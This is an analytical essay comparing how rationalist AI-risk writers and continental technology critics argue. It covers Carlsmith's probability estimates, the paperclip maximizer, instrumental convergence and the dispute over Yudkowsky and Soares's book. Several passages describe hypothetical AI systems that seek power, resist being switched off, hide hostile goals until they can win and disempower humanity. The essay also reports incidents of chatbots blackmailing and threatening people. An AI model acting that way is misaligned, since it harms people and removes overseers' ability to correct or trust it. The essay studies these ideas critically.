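# Standards of argument in rationalist AI risk writing and continental technology critique

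## Two bodies of writing about dangerous technology and the parts of an argument

Rationalist AI risk writing and continental technology critique both warn about advanced technology. Writers in the first group argue that AI systems far more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control, and they support this with probabilities, thought experiments and mathematical models. Writers in the second interpret modern technology through its history and the habits of thought that come with it, and many of them hold that the damage began long before computers. The two groups rarely accept each other's reasons, and they often complain that the other side has offered no argument at all. Whether that complaint is fair depends partly on what an argument has to contain.

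### Who writes, where, and for whom

"Rationalist" here refers to a present-day community that grew up on the internet and has little to do with Descartes or Leibniz. *Rat Traps*, Han's critical essay on the community's prose, traces the genre to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor there, started LessWrong, a separate forum whose stated aim is to improve human reasoning and decision-making. AI was an early preoccupation, and two research institutes worked on it. Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, now in Berkeley, in 2000 under another name. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It closed in April 2024, after the Faculty of Philosophy froze its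 hiring and fundraising and then declined to renew staff contracts.

Two books represent this family well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), from Oxford University Press, Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goals it had. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a bestseller for general readers, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that building such a machine would by default lead to human extinction and that governments should halt large-scale AI development everywhere. Both books build on many shorter works, especially the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on how to reason.

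Books are the exception, though. Much of the writing appears on LessWrong, on its more selective offshoot the Alignment Forum, or as preprints, and the intended reader is often a colleague. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a report on the field's distance from universities, gives speed as the usual defence. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and researchers who expect drastic change within a few years don't want to wait. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected less flattering reasons from researchers outside universities, who said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

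The actual readership is much wider. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the AI safety community's institutions, members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and are connected by forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. This community only partly overlaps with the rationalist writers on AI risk, since many people who work on making AI systems safe have no attachment to LessWrong. The label "rationalist AI risk writing" covers work on AI catastrophe by the circle around the forum and the two institutes, and by writers who share its methods.

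The second family, continental technology critique, takes its name from the split between analytic and continental philosophy. In *The Analytic-Continental Divide, and How to Transcend It*, Hanna dates this split to the years after 1945 and attributes it to cultural politics and a contest for university departments, though Hanna openly opposes the analytic side. The family consists of writing on technology that draws on a particular set of European thinkers, including the German philosopher Martin Heidegger; the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists influenced by Marx; Michel Foucault, who wrote histories of prisons, clinics and the human sciences; and Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, two French philosophers of technical objects.

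The best-known text in continental technology critique is Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), on enframing, a way of seeing in which everything appears as a resource to be ordered and stored. Yuk Hui, who studied computer engineering before philosophy, is probably the most prominent living writer in the tradition. *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016) takes up Heidegger's question from outside Europe, and *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) traces the idea of self-correcting systems from German philosophy into computing. University presses, small theory presses and humanities journals publish most of this work, and some, including essays by Hui, appears in the art journal *e-flux*. Its writers usually expect readers to know some Kant, Marx or Heidegger already.

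The word "continental" is geographically misleading, since many of these critics write in English. Many have also never worked in a philosophy department. Alexander Galloway, who draws on Foucault to analyse internet protocols, teaches media and communication in New York. N. Katherine Hayles, who has written for decades on computing and the idea of the posthuman, made her career in literature departments.

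Both labels cover writers who disagree with one another. Bostrom's book hedges often where Yudkowsky and Soares do not. One of the sharper reviews of their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Clara Collier, appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to the rationalists, and found the book less coherent than their earlier work. Among the continental critics, Herbert Marcuse, a leading Frankfurt School writer on technology, had been Heidegger's student and broke with him over Nazism. An objection that defeats one writer's argument may therefore not apply to the others in the same group.

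Some writers also cross between the two traditions. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, used Heidegger in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) to argue that the AI programs of the day would fail at ordinary human skills, an interpretive argument whose prediction could be checked. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), David Roden takes speculation about superhuman machines seriously and draws on both analytic and continental sources. Rationalists engage a little with the other tradition too. Han finds them debating the work of philosophers of science such as Paul Feyerabend, and encountering the French theorist René Girard mainly through the investor Peter Thiel. Han also compares rationalist posts to much postmodern scholarship, since both assume a reader who already belongs to the group.

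Three terms help distinguish what each side typically produces. A *credence* is a degree of belief stated as a probability between 0 and 1, so a person whose credence in an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1 thinks it has a 10 percent chance of happening. A *genealogy* is an account of how a belief, concept or practice arose, offered as a reason to see it differently. A *diagnosis* is an interpretation of what a technology, or a way of talking about it, reveals or hides, and does not forecast a dated event. A credence and a diagnosis about the same machine are sometimes answers to different questions.

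### Toulmin's six parts

Two such different bodies of writing are easier to compare using a description of argument that neither side wrote for its own use, such as the one by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin (1958) attacked an assumption common among English-speaking philosophers, that any significant argument can take the form of a strict deduction, like a proof in geometry. Philosophers disliked the book, but lawyers, psychologists and teachers of communication kept it in print because it fitted the reasoning they dealt with.

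Toulmin's method is to imagine a speaker who asserts something and a challenger who keeps asking questions. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, set out the questions in order, and Toulmin's own example shows what each one elicits. The speaker asserts that Harry is a British subject, which is the *claim*. The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" and the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. Facts of this kind are the *grounds*, which Toulmin at first called data.

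The challenger may accept the fact but not see how it supports the claim, and so ask, "How do you get there?" The answer is the *warrant*, the rule that licenses the step from grounds to claim. Here, the rule is that a person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the speaker is entitled to say only that Harry is *presumably* British, and "presumably" is the *qualifier*. The possible exceptions make up the *rebuttal*, such as that both of Harry's parents were foreigners or that he has since become an American. Finally, the challenger may ask of the rule itself, "Why do you think that?" The answer is the *backing*, in this case the nationality laws.

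Separating warrant from grounds is useful, even though one could add the rule to the list of facts, because people check the two in different places. A birth register establishes where Harry was born, but the nationality that follows from his birthplace depends on the law. That law has changed since Toulmin wrote, and birth in Bermuda has not been enough by itself to confer British nationality on people born from 1983 onwards. If Harry had been born after the change, he could produce the same kind of birth certificate, but the argument would fail because the backing no longer supports the warrant.

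*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that a superintelligent AI built with present methods would not share human values. The grounds are that engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and they cannot read those numbers well enough to find a goal and correct it. The warrant is roughly that a system selected for performing well ends up with goals of its own, which are rarely the ones its makers intended. For backing, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes and produced creatures that use contraception. They can add incidents in which chatbots did things their developers never intended, such as threatening a reporter. Their qualifier is extremely strong, since they think it "vanishingly unlikely" that the AI's goals would match human values.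 An obvious rebuttal is "unless researchers learn to set or inspect a system's goals before it becomes that powerful".

This layout makes it easier to disagree with the argument productively. The grounds are fairly uncontroversial, and many engineers who reject the conclusion would accept them. The main questions are whether the warrant holds and whether its backing is good enough for so strong a qualifier. One analogy and a handful of incidents make a decent case that trained systems *may* acquire unwanted goals, but it is much harder to get from there to "vanishingly unlikely". Harry's lawyer can cite a statute that states when the rule applies and when it does not, but nobody has anything comparable for minds that do not yet exist.

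A continental critic might challenge none of the six parts and instead ask why writers on AI describe intelligence as the efficient pursuit of goals, and the world as a stock of resources for pursuing them. The critic might also ask where that picture came from and what it makes hard to notice. Toulmin's scheme has no obvious place for these questions because, as Hitchcock and Verheij point out, Toulmin concentrated on one use of argument, the defence of a claim that somebody has asserted. A genealogy can have another purpose, such as leading readers to question a concept that had seemed inevitable. Anyone who sorts such a text into Toulmin's six parts will probably find some of them missing. That might mean that the writer has no reasons, or that the writer was not defending a claim.

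This defence no longer holds once the critic asserts that the picture of intelligence is *wrong*, or that people should stop building on it. The critic has then made a claim, and the challenger may ask what supports it.

### Standards for every field and standards for one

Toulmin thought that some features of argument hold everywhere and others vary from field to field. The layout is constant, since a speaker in any subject can be asked for grounds and for a warrant. He thought the force of words like "impossible" and "probably" is constant too. To call something impossible is to rule it out, whether the speaker is a physicist or a tax lawyer. But the criteria for using the word vary, as does the kind of backing that counts. A physicist rules things out by appeal to laws of nature, and a lawyer by appeal to a statute. Toulmin drew the strong conclusion that validity is "an intra-field, not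 an inter-field notion" (quoted in Godden 2009, *The Epistemic Utility of Toulmin’s Argument Fields*).

If that is right, an argument can be good by the standards of its own field and still lack the merits that another field demands. This view can appeal to anyone whose work outsiders dismiss. A critic trained on Heidegger could reply that demands for probabilities belong to a different field, and a forecaster could say the same about demands for historical self-awareness.

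Godden objects that if every standard belongs to some field, then nobody can rank the standards themselves, and each field's verdicts are as good as any other's. We would have to accept, for example, that an astrologer's prophecies rest on astrologically good arguments, with no further standard by which to criticize them. Fields may reasonably differ in how much error they tolerate, as geologists accept a rougher analysis of a rock than gemologists do. But some arguments fail to connect their reasons to the truth of their conclusions, and being popular in a discipline doesn't make them any better. Godden would drop fields altogether and judge each warrant by how reliably it leads from truths to truths, with the required reliability depending on what the arguer is trying to do.

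Theorists also disagree about what a field is. Godden lists five kinds of answer, among them that a field is a subject matter, a community of arguers, or a practice for solving problems. Rationalists and continental critics largely share a subject matter, the dangers of advanced technology, but they are clearly separate communities. So a writer who wants to use Toulmin to reject the other side's standards has to treat fields as something like communities, and that definition is the most vulnerable to the objection about the astrologer.

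Other theorists have tried to keep the variety without the relativism. Hitchcock and Verheij describe James Freeman's proposal to sort warrants by how people come to know that they are reliable. Some are knowable by reason alone, while others rest on observation, on the rules of an institution, or on a judgement of value. Observation would then be the test of the evolution analogy, whoever uses it, and of a historian's claim about how engineers came to talk of goals. In the same collection, Thomas Goodnight suggests that an arguer sometimes has to justify the choice of field as well as the argument made inside it. Goodnight developed this idea for public decisions about risk, where many kinds of reason are relevant and conflict, as they surely do in decisions about AI.

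The question throughout this report is whether the two sides break a common standard or use different ones. If the standard is common, some of the work on each side may be badly argued, for example because it gives a credence without support or an interpretation that no evidence could count against. If the standards differ, each side may be arguing well on its own terms, and the dispute may be what the philosopher Robert Fogelin called a deep disagreement, in which the parties lack the shared commitments that argument needs. The answer may differ between texts, or even between steps in the same text. When Yudkowsky and Soares describe how engineers train a model, or when Hui describes where an engineering concept came from, readers from either camp can check the facts in much the same way. It is much less clear that they would agree on what follows from those facts.

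## Explicit probabilities as arguments

In Toulmin's layout, a credence takes the place of the qualifier. Where a cautious speaker would say that Harry is "presumably" a British subject, a rationalist writer says that AI has, for example, a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by a certain date. A writer who gives so low a figure is usually arguing that the chance is too high to ignore, as a 5 percent chance of a crash would be for anyone boarding a plane.

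People usually call such a figure *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Its meaning varies because "doom" can cover extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, also finds no standard method for calculating it. Many people simply state a number, but Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, showed how he reached his.

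### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) tried to set out the case for AI catastrophe in enough detail that readers could say which part they rejected. The case concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objectives would have a reason to seek it.

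The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a credence conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
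| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is valid because the credences are conditional. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B *given* A, and the same rule extends to any number of steps. So the 40 percent beside premise 5 is Carlsmith's credence that AI will disempower humanity if power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, not his overall credence that it will.

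Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, which gives them equal weight, but he supports some better than others. For premise 3, he argues that alignment is hard because current training methods select systems by their measured behaviour, without giving engineers direct control over objectives. Against this, he notes that testing should expose many faults before deployment and that companies have reason to fear lawsuits and regulators. For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. But premise 1 rests on a personal forecast of AI progress that he does not defend in the report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6.

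Carlsmith also recalculated the probability with low guesses for every premise, which gave about 1 percent, and with high guesses, which gave about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He regarded the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity alone.

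In May 2022, thirteen months after the report, Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent, but he did not publish new credences for the premises. In an exchange with Nate Soares, he had said that he was thinking of revising premise 5, since a world with that much AI damage may already be close to losing control. Raising that credence from 40 to 80 percent would bring the product to just over 10 percent. All these numbers are now dated, and the forecast behind premise 1 is more than five years old. Carlsmith asked readers to hold them "very lightly" and said that his main point was the seriousness of the risk.

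### How the number of steps shapes the answer

If someone is 90 percent sure of each of six steps, the chance that all six hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. At 80 percent a step it is 26 percent, and at 50 percent a step it is 1.6 percent. Multiplying the probabilities is often a useful correction, because a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. But anyone who wants a small number can also get one by adding steps.

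Yudkowsky named this pattern in a 2016 post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for rationalist ideas, gives the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 percent.

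The entry allows that a low forecast in August may have been reasonable. The error was more likely in the probabilities for the later stages. Watching a candidate win four times shows that the candidate is strong, but it is hard to learn as much from only imagining those wins. Silver also treated every stage as necessary, but Trump collected so many delegates that the expected fight at the convention never took place. People also tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so each extra stage lowers the overall probability. Yudkowsky advised avoiding this style of reasoning altogether.

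That advice goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct. Any fault must lie in the figures or in the choice of steps.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought it was far higher. He also argued that if a writer tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between those figures, so it might reflect the format more than the evidence.

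Carlsmith had anticipated some of this by including a three-premise version in an appendix, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is also about 5 percent, whereas on Soares's account it should have been higher. But this is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour, because he already knew the first answer and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

Soares's remedy was to ask what must go right. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival is then 22.5 percent, so modest-looking estimates can imply a high risk as well as a low one. Soares offered those figures only as an illustration. His own credences for Carlsmith's three premises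 were 85, 95 and 95 percent, or 77 percent in all. When he tried the six-premise version, he got 69 percent and took the drop as a sign that the format was affecting him too.

Carlsmith replied that multiplying is right for claims that do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. The skill lies in dividing an argument into as many steps as it has. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might cope with a shorter deadline or a less competent research community. They disagree about how easily disaster can be avoided, because Carlsmith thinks it would require several safeguards to fail, while Soares thinks survival would require several difficult things to succeed. Each has to defend that view before multiplying the probabilities is of much use.

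The same dispute came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent. He gave a 90 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align it, 30 percent that better methods fail too, 40 percent that no near miss leads people to shut it down, and 80 percent that it can then defeat humanity. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones.

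Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that saying so is not enough. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to an "outside view" of each step, a general sense of how uncertain such claims are. Harms applied the same reasoning to survival. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, which sounds cautious enough for any single year, its chance of dying from it within the century is 63 percent.

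Calculating risk from the ways humanity might survive can produce a high or a low estimate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four such ways: science hits a barrier, governments ban the research, powerful systems have goals that keep them harmless, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They argue that this puts the burden on sceptics to say which story they believe. But any one of the four is enough, so a catastrophe requires all four to fail, and a 50 percent chance of each gives a risk of only about 6 percent. To get below 1 percent, an optimist would need about 68 percent confidence in each story, assuming the earlier ones had failed. The paper argues that ruling out any significant risk takes unreasonable confidence, but an optimist might well accept 68 percent.

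### Poets and mathematicians

The classic argument for stating probabilities as numbers, despite the many ways this can go wrong, comes from American intelligence. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recalls an official estimate from March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department planner asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

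Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. He called the colleagues who resisted "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that writing about uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also wanted to keep phrases such as "may well". Kent replied that writers use such phrases to hint at odds they lack the evidence to state. He conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss the precision however carefully a writer supplies it. Heard's *Review War and Chance*, a review of a later book on uncertainty in foreign policy, says that Kent had by then campaigned for 14 years without getting the CIA to adopt a common vocabulary.

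Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, sent to people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, follows Kent in preferring even rough probabilities to words like "plausible". Carlsmith's exchange with Soares shows the benefit. Both could have called AI catastrophe a serious possibility and appeared to agree. Their figures for the three-premise version show that they differ less on whether the systems will arrive by 2070 (65 percent for Carlsmith, 85 for Soares) than on whether the systems will be hard to make safe (35 and 95) and whether unsafe ones will cause a catastrophe (20 and 95).

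Kent also wanted analysts to write only "possible", without an adjective, when nobody could estimate the odds of an important event. He knew that officials would press for more, and gave the example of a planner who needs figures for China's future missiles and threatens to ask somebody less expert. When his own office had to produce tables about weapons that did not yet exist, it printed a warning across them in red, in case they became separated from the caveats. Writers usually quote Carlsmith's 5 percent without its range of 1 to 40 percent.

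### Whether anything stands behind the number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of AI catastrophe to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, the *reference class*. They argue that extinction by AI has no such class, and that the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, though nobody has seen one strike, by using physics to extrapolate from counts of small impacts. No comparable theory covers technical progress and government. Forecasters therefore have only personal judgement to rely on, and a good record on elections would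 not show that they can forecast AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on probability estimates for unique events. They accept in principle that people can make such estimates, and they don't mind companies or academics doing so. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's hunch qualifies.

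Carlsmith's figures are judgements of this kind, although he explains them at far greater length than the word "hunch" suggests. But his reasons do not establish specific numbers. His discussion of premise 3 would support 25 or 60 percent about as well as 40, and changing that one figure from 25 to 60 raises the total from 3 percent to nearly 8.

One reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act on an unstated one. Carlsmith argues that people who care about the future and can affect it are already betting on it, whether or not they make forecasts. Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, also defends the use of such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident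 of this if nobody can estimate that risk.

The reply is partly right. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. Judged only by expected costs, the rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 1 in 10,000. A government that judges the rule this way and rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower. Its decision implies an upper limit on the probability, but not a specific value.

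But the government might not be weighing expected costs. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that method here, because losses on the scale of extinction can make almost any measure look worthwhile. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. A government that follows them needs no estimate, but it does need to explain why exposing people to a risk requires less justification than regulating a company, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't say enough about that.

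The best recent version of the objection still uses numbers but changes what they measure. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for a policy institute at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) asks the reader to imagine a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible sides have stars, so 1/3 is a fair estimate of the chance of rolling one. But the whole die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn calls the 1/6 the *Belief* in a star and the 4/6 its *Plausibility*, and attributes the gap between them to ignorance.

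On this scheme, a 25 percent credence in catastrophe can mean different things. One expert may have evidence that fully supports a division of 25 to 75. Another may be almost ignorant, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, and reach 25 percent because the little evidence available splits one to three. The second expert should expect to learn much more from further research, which an official deciding what to fund would want to know. But the new figures still come from somebody's judgement, and an official given a range of 0.001 to 0.997 still has to decide what to do.

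### Correction, stakes and grounds

Stating a credence makes a change of mind visible. When Carlsmith went from 5 percent to more than 10, readers could see that he had at least doubled his estimate, whereas a writer who went from "a real risk" to "a serious risk" could deny having changed their mind. Credences for separate premises are even more useful, because a critic can replace one of them and work out what follows. Events correct such estimates much less readily, because someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance by 2070 already expects that year to arrive without one.

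Numbers also let people compare stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks how much a planner should pay to bring the risk down to zero, which can't be worked out from a phrase like "serious possibility." For a planner who weighs only expected losses, removing a 1 percent chance of losing $100 trillion is worth up to $1 trillion, and removing a 10 percent chance is worth ten times as much. The economists calculate their totals from four component probabilities, which they describe as rough guesses loosely tied to what experts have said, so the sums they recommend spending can be no more reliable than those guesses.

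A single figure for p(doom) can also hide what the danger depends on, which is why Harms, who is far more worried than Bentham's Bulldog, detests the habit of quoting one. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and that includes the chance of a worldwide ban. If people adopted a ban because they were frightened, p(doom) would fall, and someone could cite the lower figure as a reason not to be frightened. The relevant probability for deciding whether to ban superintelligence is the probability of doom if somebody builds it.

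Stating a probability does not give readers grounds to believe it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how language models answered a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their answer is close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, but it would be odd to count it as independent support, since the models were probably trained on a great deal of human writing about p(doom). To judge either figure, a reader has to examine the arguments behind it, such as those about whether engineers can control what a trained system aims at and whether people would respond in time to a trillion-dollar accident.

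## Thought experiments and parables

Rationalist writers often present the reasoning behind their probabilities as a story about an imaginary machine. The best known is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers create such a machine by accident, through a mistake in its goal system, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. At the time, Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help prevent other disasters.

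Writers have since used the story to support at least three claims: that great intelligence does not guarantee good goals, that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to acquire resources, and that real AI systems will behave as the story describes. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

### What the paperclip maximizer can establish

A single possible counterexample would refute the claim, sometimes made, that any machine far more intelligent than we are would be too wise to do anything so pointless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the general point as the *orthogonality thesis*: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay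 intelligent for long.

The paperclip maximizer supports this thesis nearly on its own, without any data about real machines. The argument is weakest where it infers that something is possible because people can imagine it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a blog commentary, finds the thesis plausible at first glance because such a machine seems logically consistent. Nobody has proved that a paperclip maximizer is impossible, but people can seem to imagine things that turn out to be impossible. For example, a program that can tell whether any other program will ever stop running sounds conceivable, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write one.

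The thesis also depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could plan well enough to be dangerous without seeing that paperclips are not worth the Earth. A philosopher might object that such a machine is not truly intelligent. Bostrom can accept that use of the word, because his concern is what the machine could do.

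The story also illustrates how a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might do harm. It could make more paperclips if it had more metal, energy and computing power, and it would make fewer if someone switched it off. The same reasoning applies to a machine that calculates digits of pi. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips might keep using spare resources to recheck its count, because each check would make it slightly more certain of success.

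This use needs further assumptions, because the 32-paperclip machine keeps gathering resources only if it maximizes expected value, gathering them has no significant drawback for it, and it has no better option. Bostrom adds that a machine without easy ways of gathering resources, or with rivals as powerful as itself, may have reason to hold back. A story can show how the reasoning works in one case, but not how many goals and situations the reasoning applies to. Later researchers tried to answer that question with theorems.

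The paperclip story by itself gives almost no reason to expect such a disaster. Ough (2025) retells it in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* with a system asked to improve a paperclip factory's output, which makes it sound like a forecast about an ordinary company. But Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easily anyone could give a machine a particular goal. He told the writer Martin Ford that the example is "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures".

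Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as maximizing paperclips, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He made this engineering claim years before companies began training AI on enormous amounts of human writing, so anyone who uses the paperclip maximizer as a forecast today needs evidence about the goals that current training methods produce.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

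Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on stories to support their prediction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with an allegory or is fiction. One of the book's three parts is entirely a story about an AI named Sable. The chapter on why training produces unwanted goals includes a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens observing Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink.

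Some of these stories need only be possible to serve their purpose. One coherent account of how Sable might defeat humanity is a fair answer to a reader who thinks no machine ever could, though it does not show that such a defeat is likely.

Other stories matter more to the argument. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that AI might improve slowly by comparing it to enslaved dragons. How fast the young dragons grew would hardly matter, because the adults would eventually turn on their masters together. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up more slowly would make them safer. That is a little unfair, since the inventors of a story may decide how its dragons behave, and extra time is useless if the adults are hostile whatever their keepers do. The bigger problem is that the story assumes keepers can't learn from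 each young dragon how to raise a friendlier one. If they could, slow growth would help a great deal, and the two sides disagree about whether AI developers can learn in this way.

### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a large stake in this dispute. They founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs train their models, and which aims eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work. Their founding statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), describes the potential market as the wages of the entire world, about $60 trillion a year. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would probably ruin the business. That is a good reason to check the essay carefully, but its arguments could still be sound.

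Their main charge is that the book presents almost no evidence from real AI systems and protects its theory from evidence that might count against it. They want a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems people already use, not an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable to demand. They think the theory most naturally predicts that people would often catch AIs plotting against humanity, and they write that this rarely if ever happens.

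Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendly behaviour as weak evidence about its motives, because developers train chatbots until they behave that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the cookies, but nobody takes the sinister one seriously without specific evidence. One weakness of the comparison is that people know from long experience that coworkers hardly ever poison one another, but have no such experience with machines more capable than themselves.

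The essay is also inconsistent in calling the theory untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents that they think reveal alien drives, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are distinctly human and therefore support the opposite conclusion. But if chatbots' behaviour can count against the theory, the theory can be tested. The essay's better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers would make language models friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with the result.

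The most direct reply to the essay by Barnett and colleagues came from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader had reposted it. The commenter wrote that many arguments about AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. When researchers do produce it in weaker systems, people dismiss the experiment as artificial.

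This is partly right. If a system with unwanted goals would hide them until it could win, both sides should expect good behaviour beforehand, and seeing more of it will do little to settle the dispute. That inference is valid without any experiment. But its premise is an empirical claim, which requires that training produces long-term goals and that a system can judge when it is strong enough to act on them. Researchers can at least partly investigate both in existing models.

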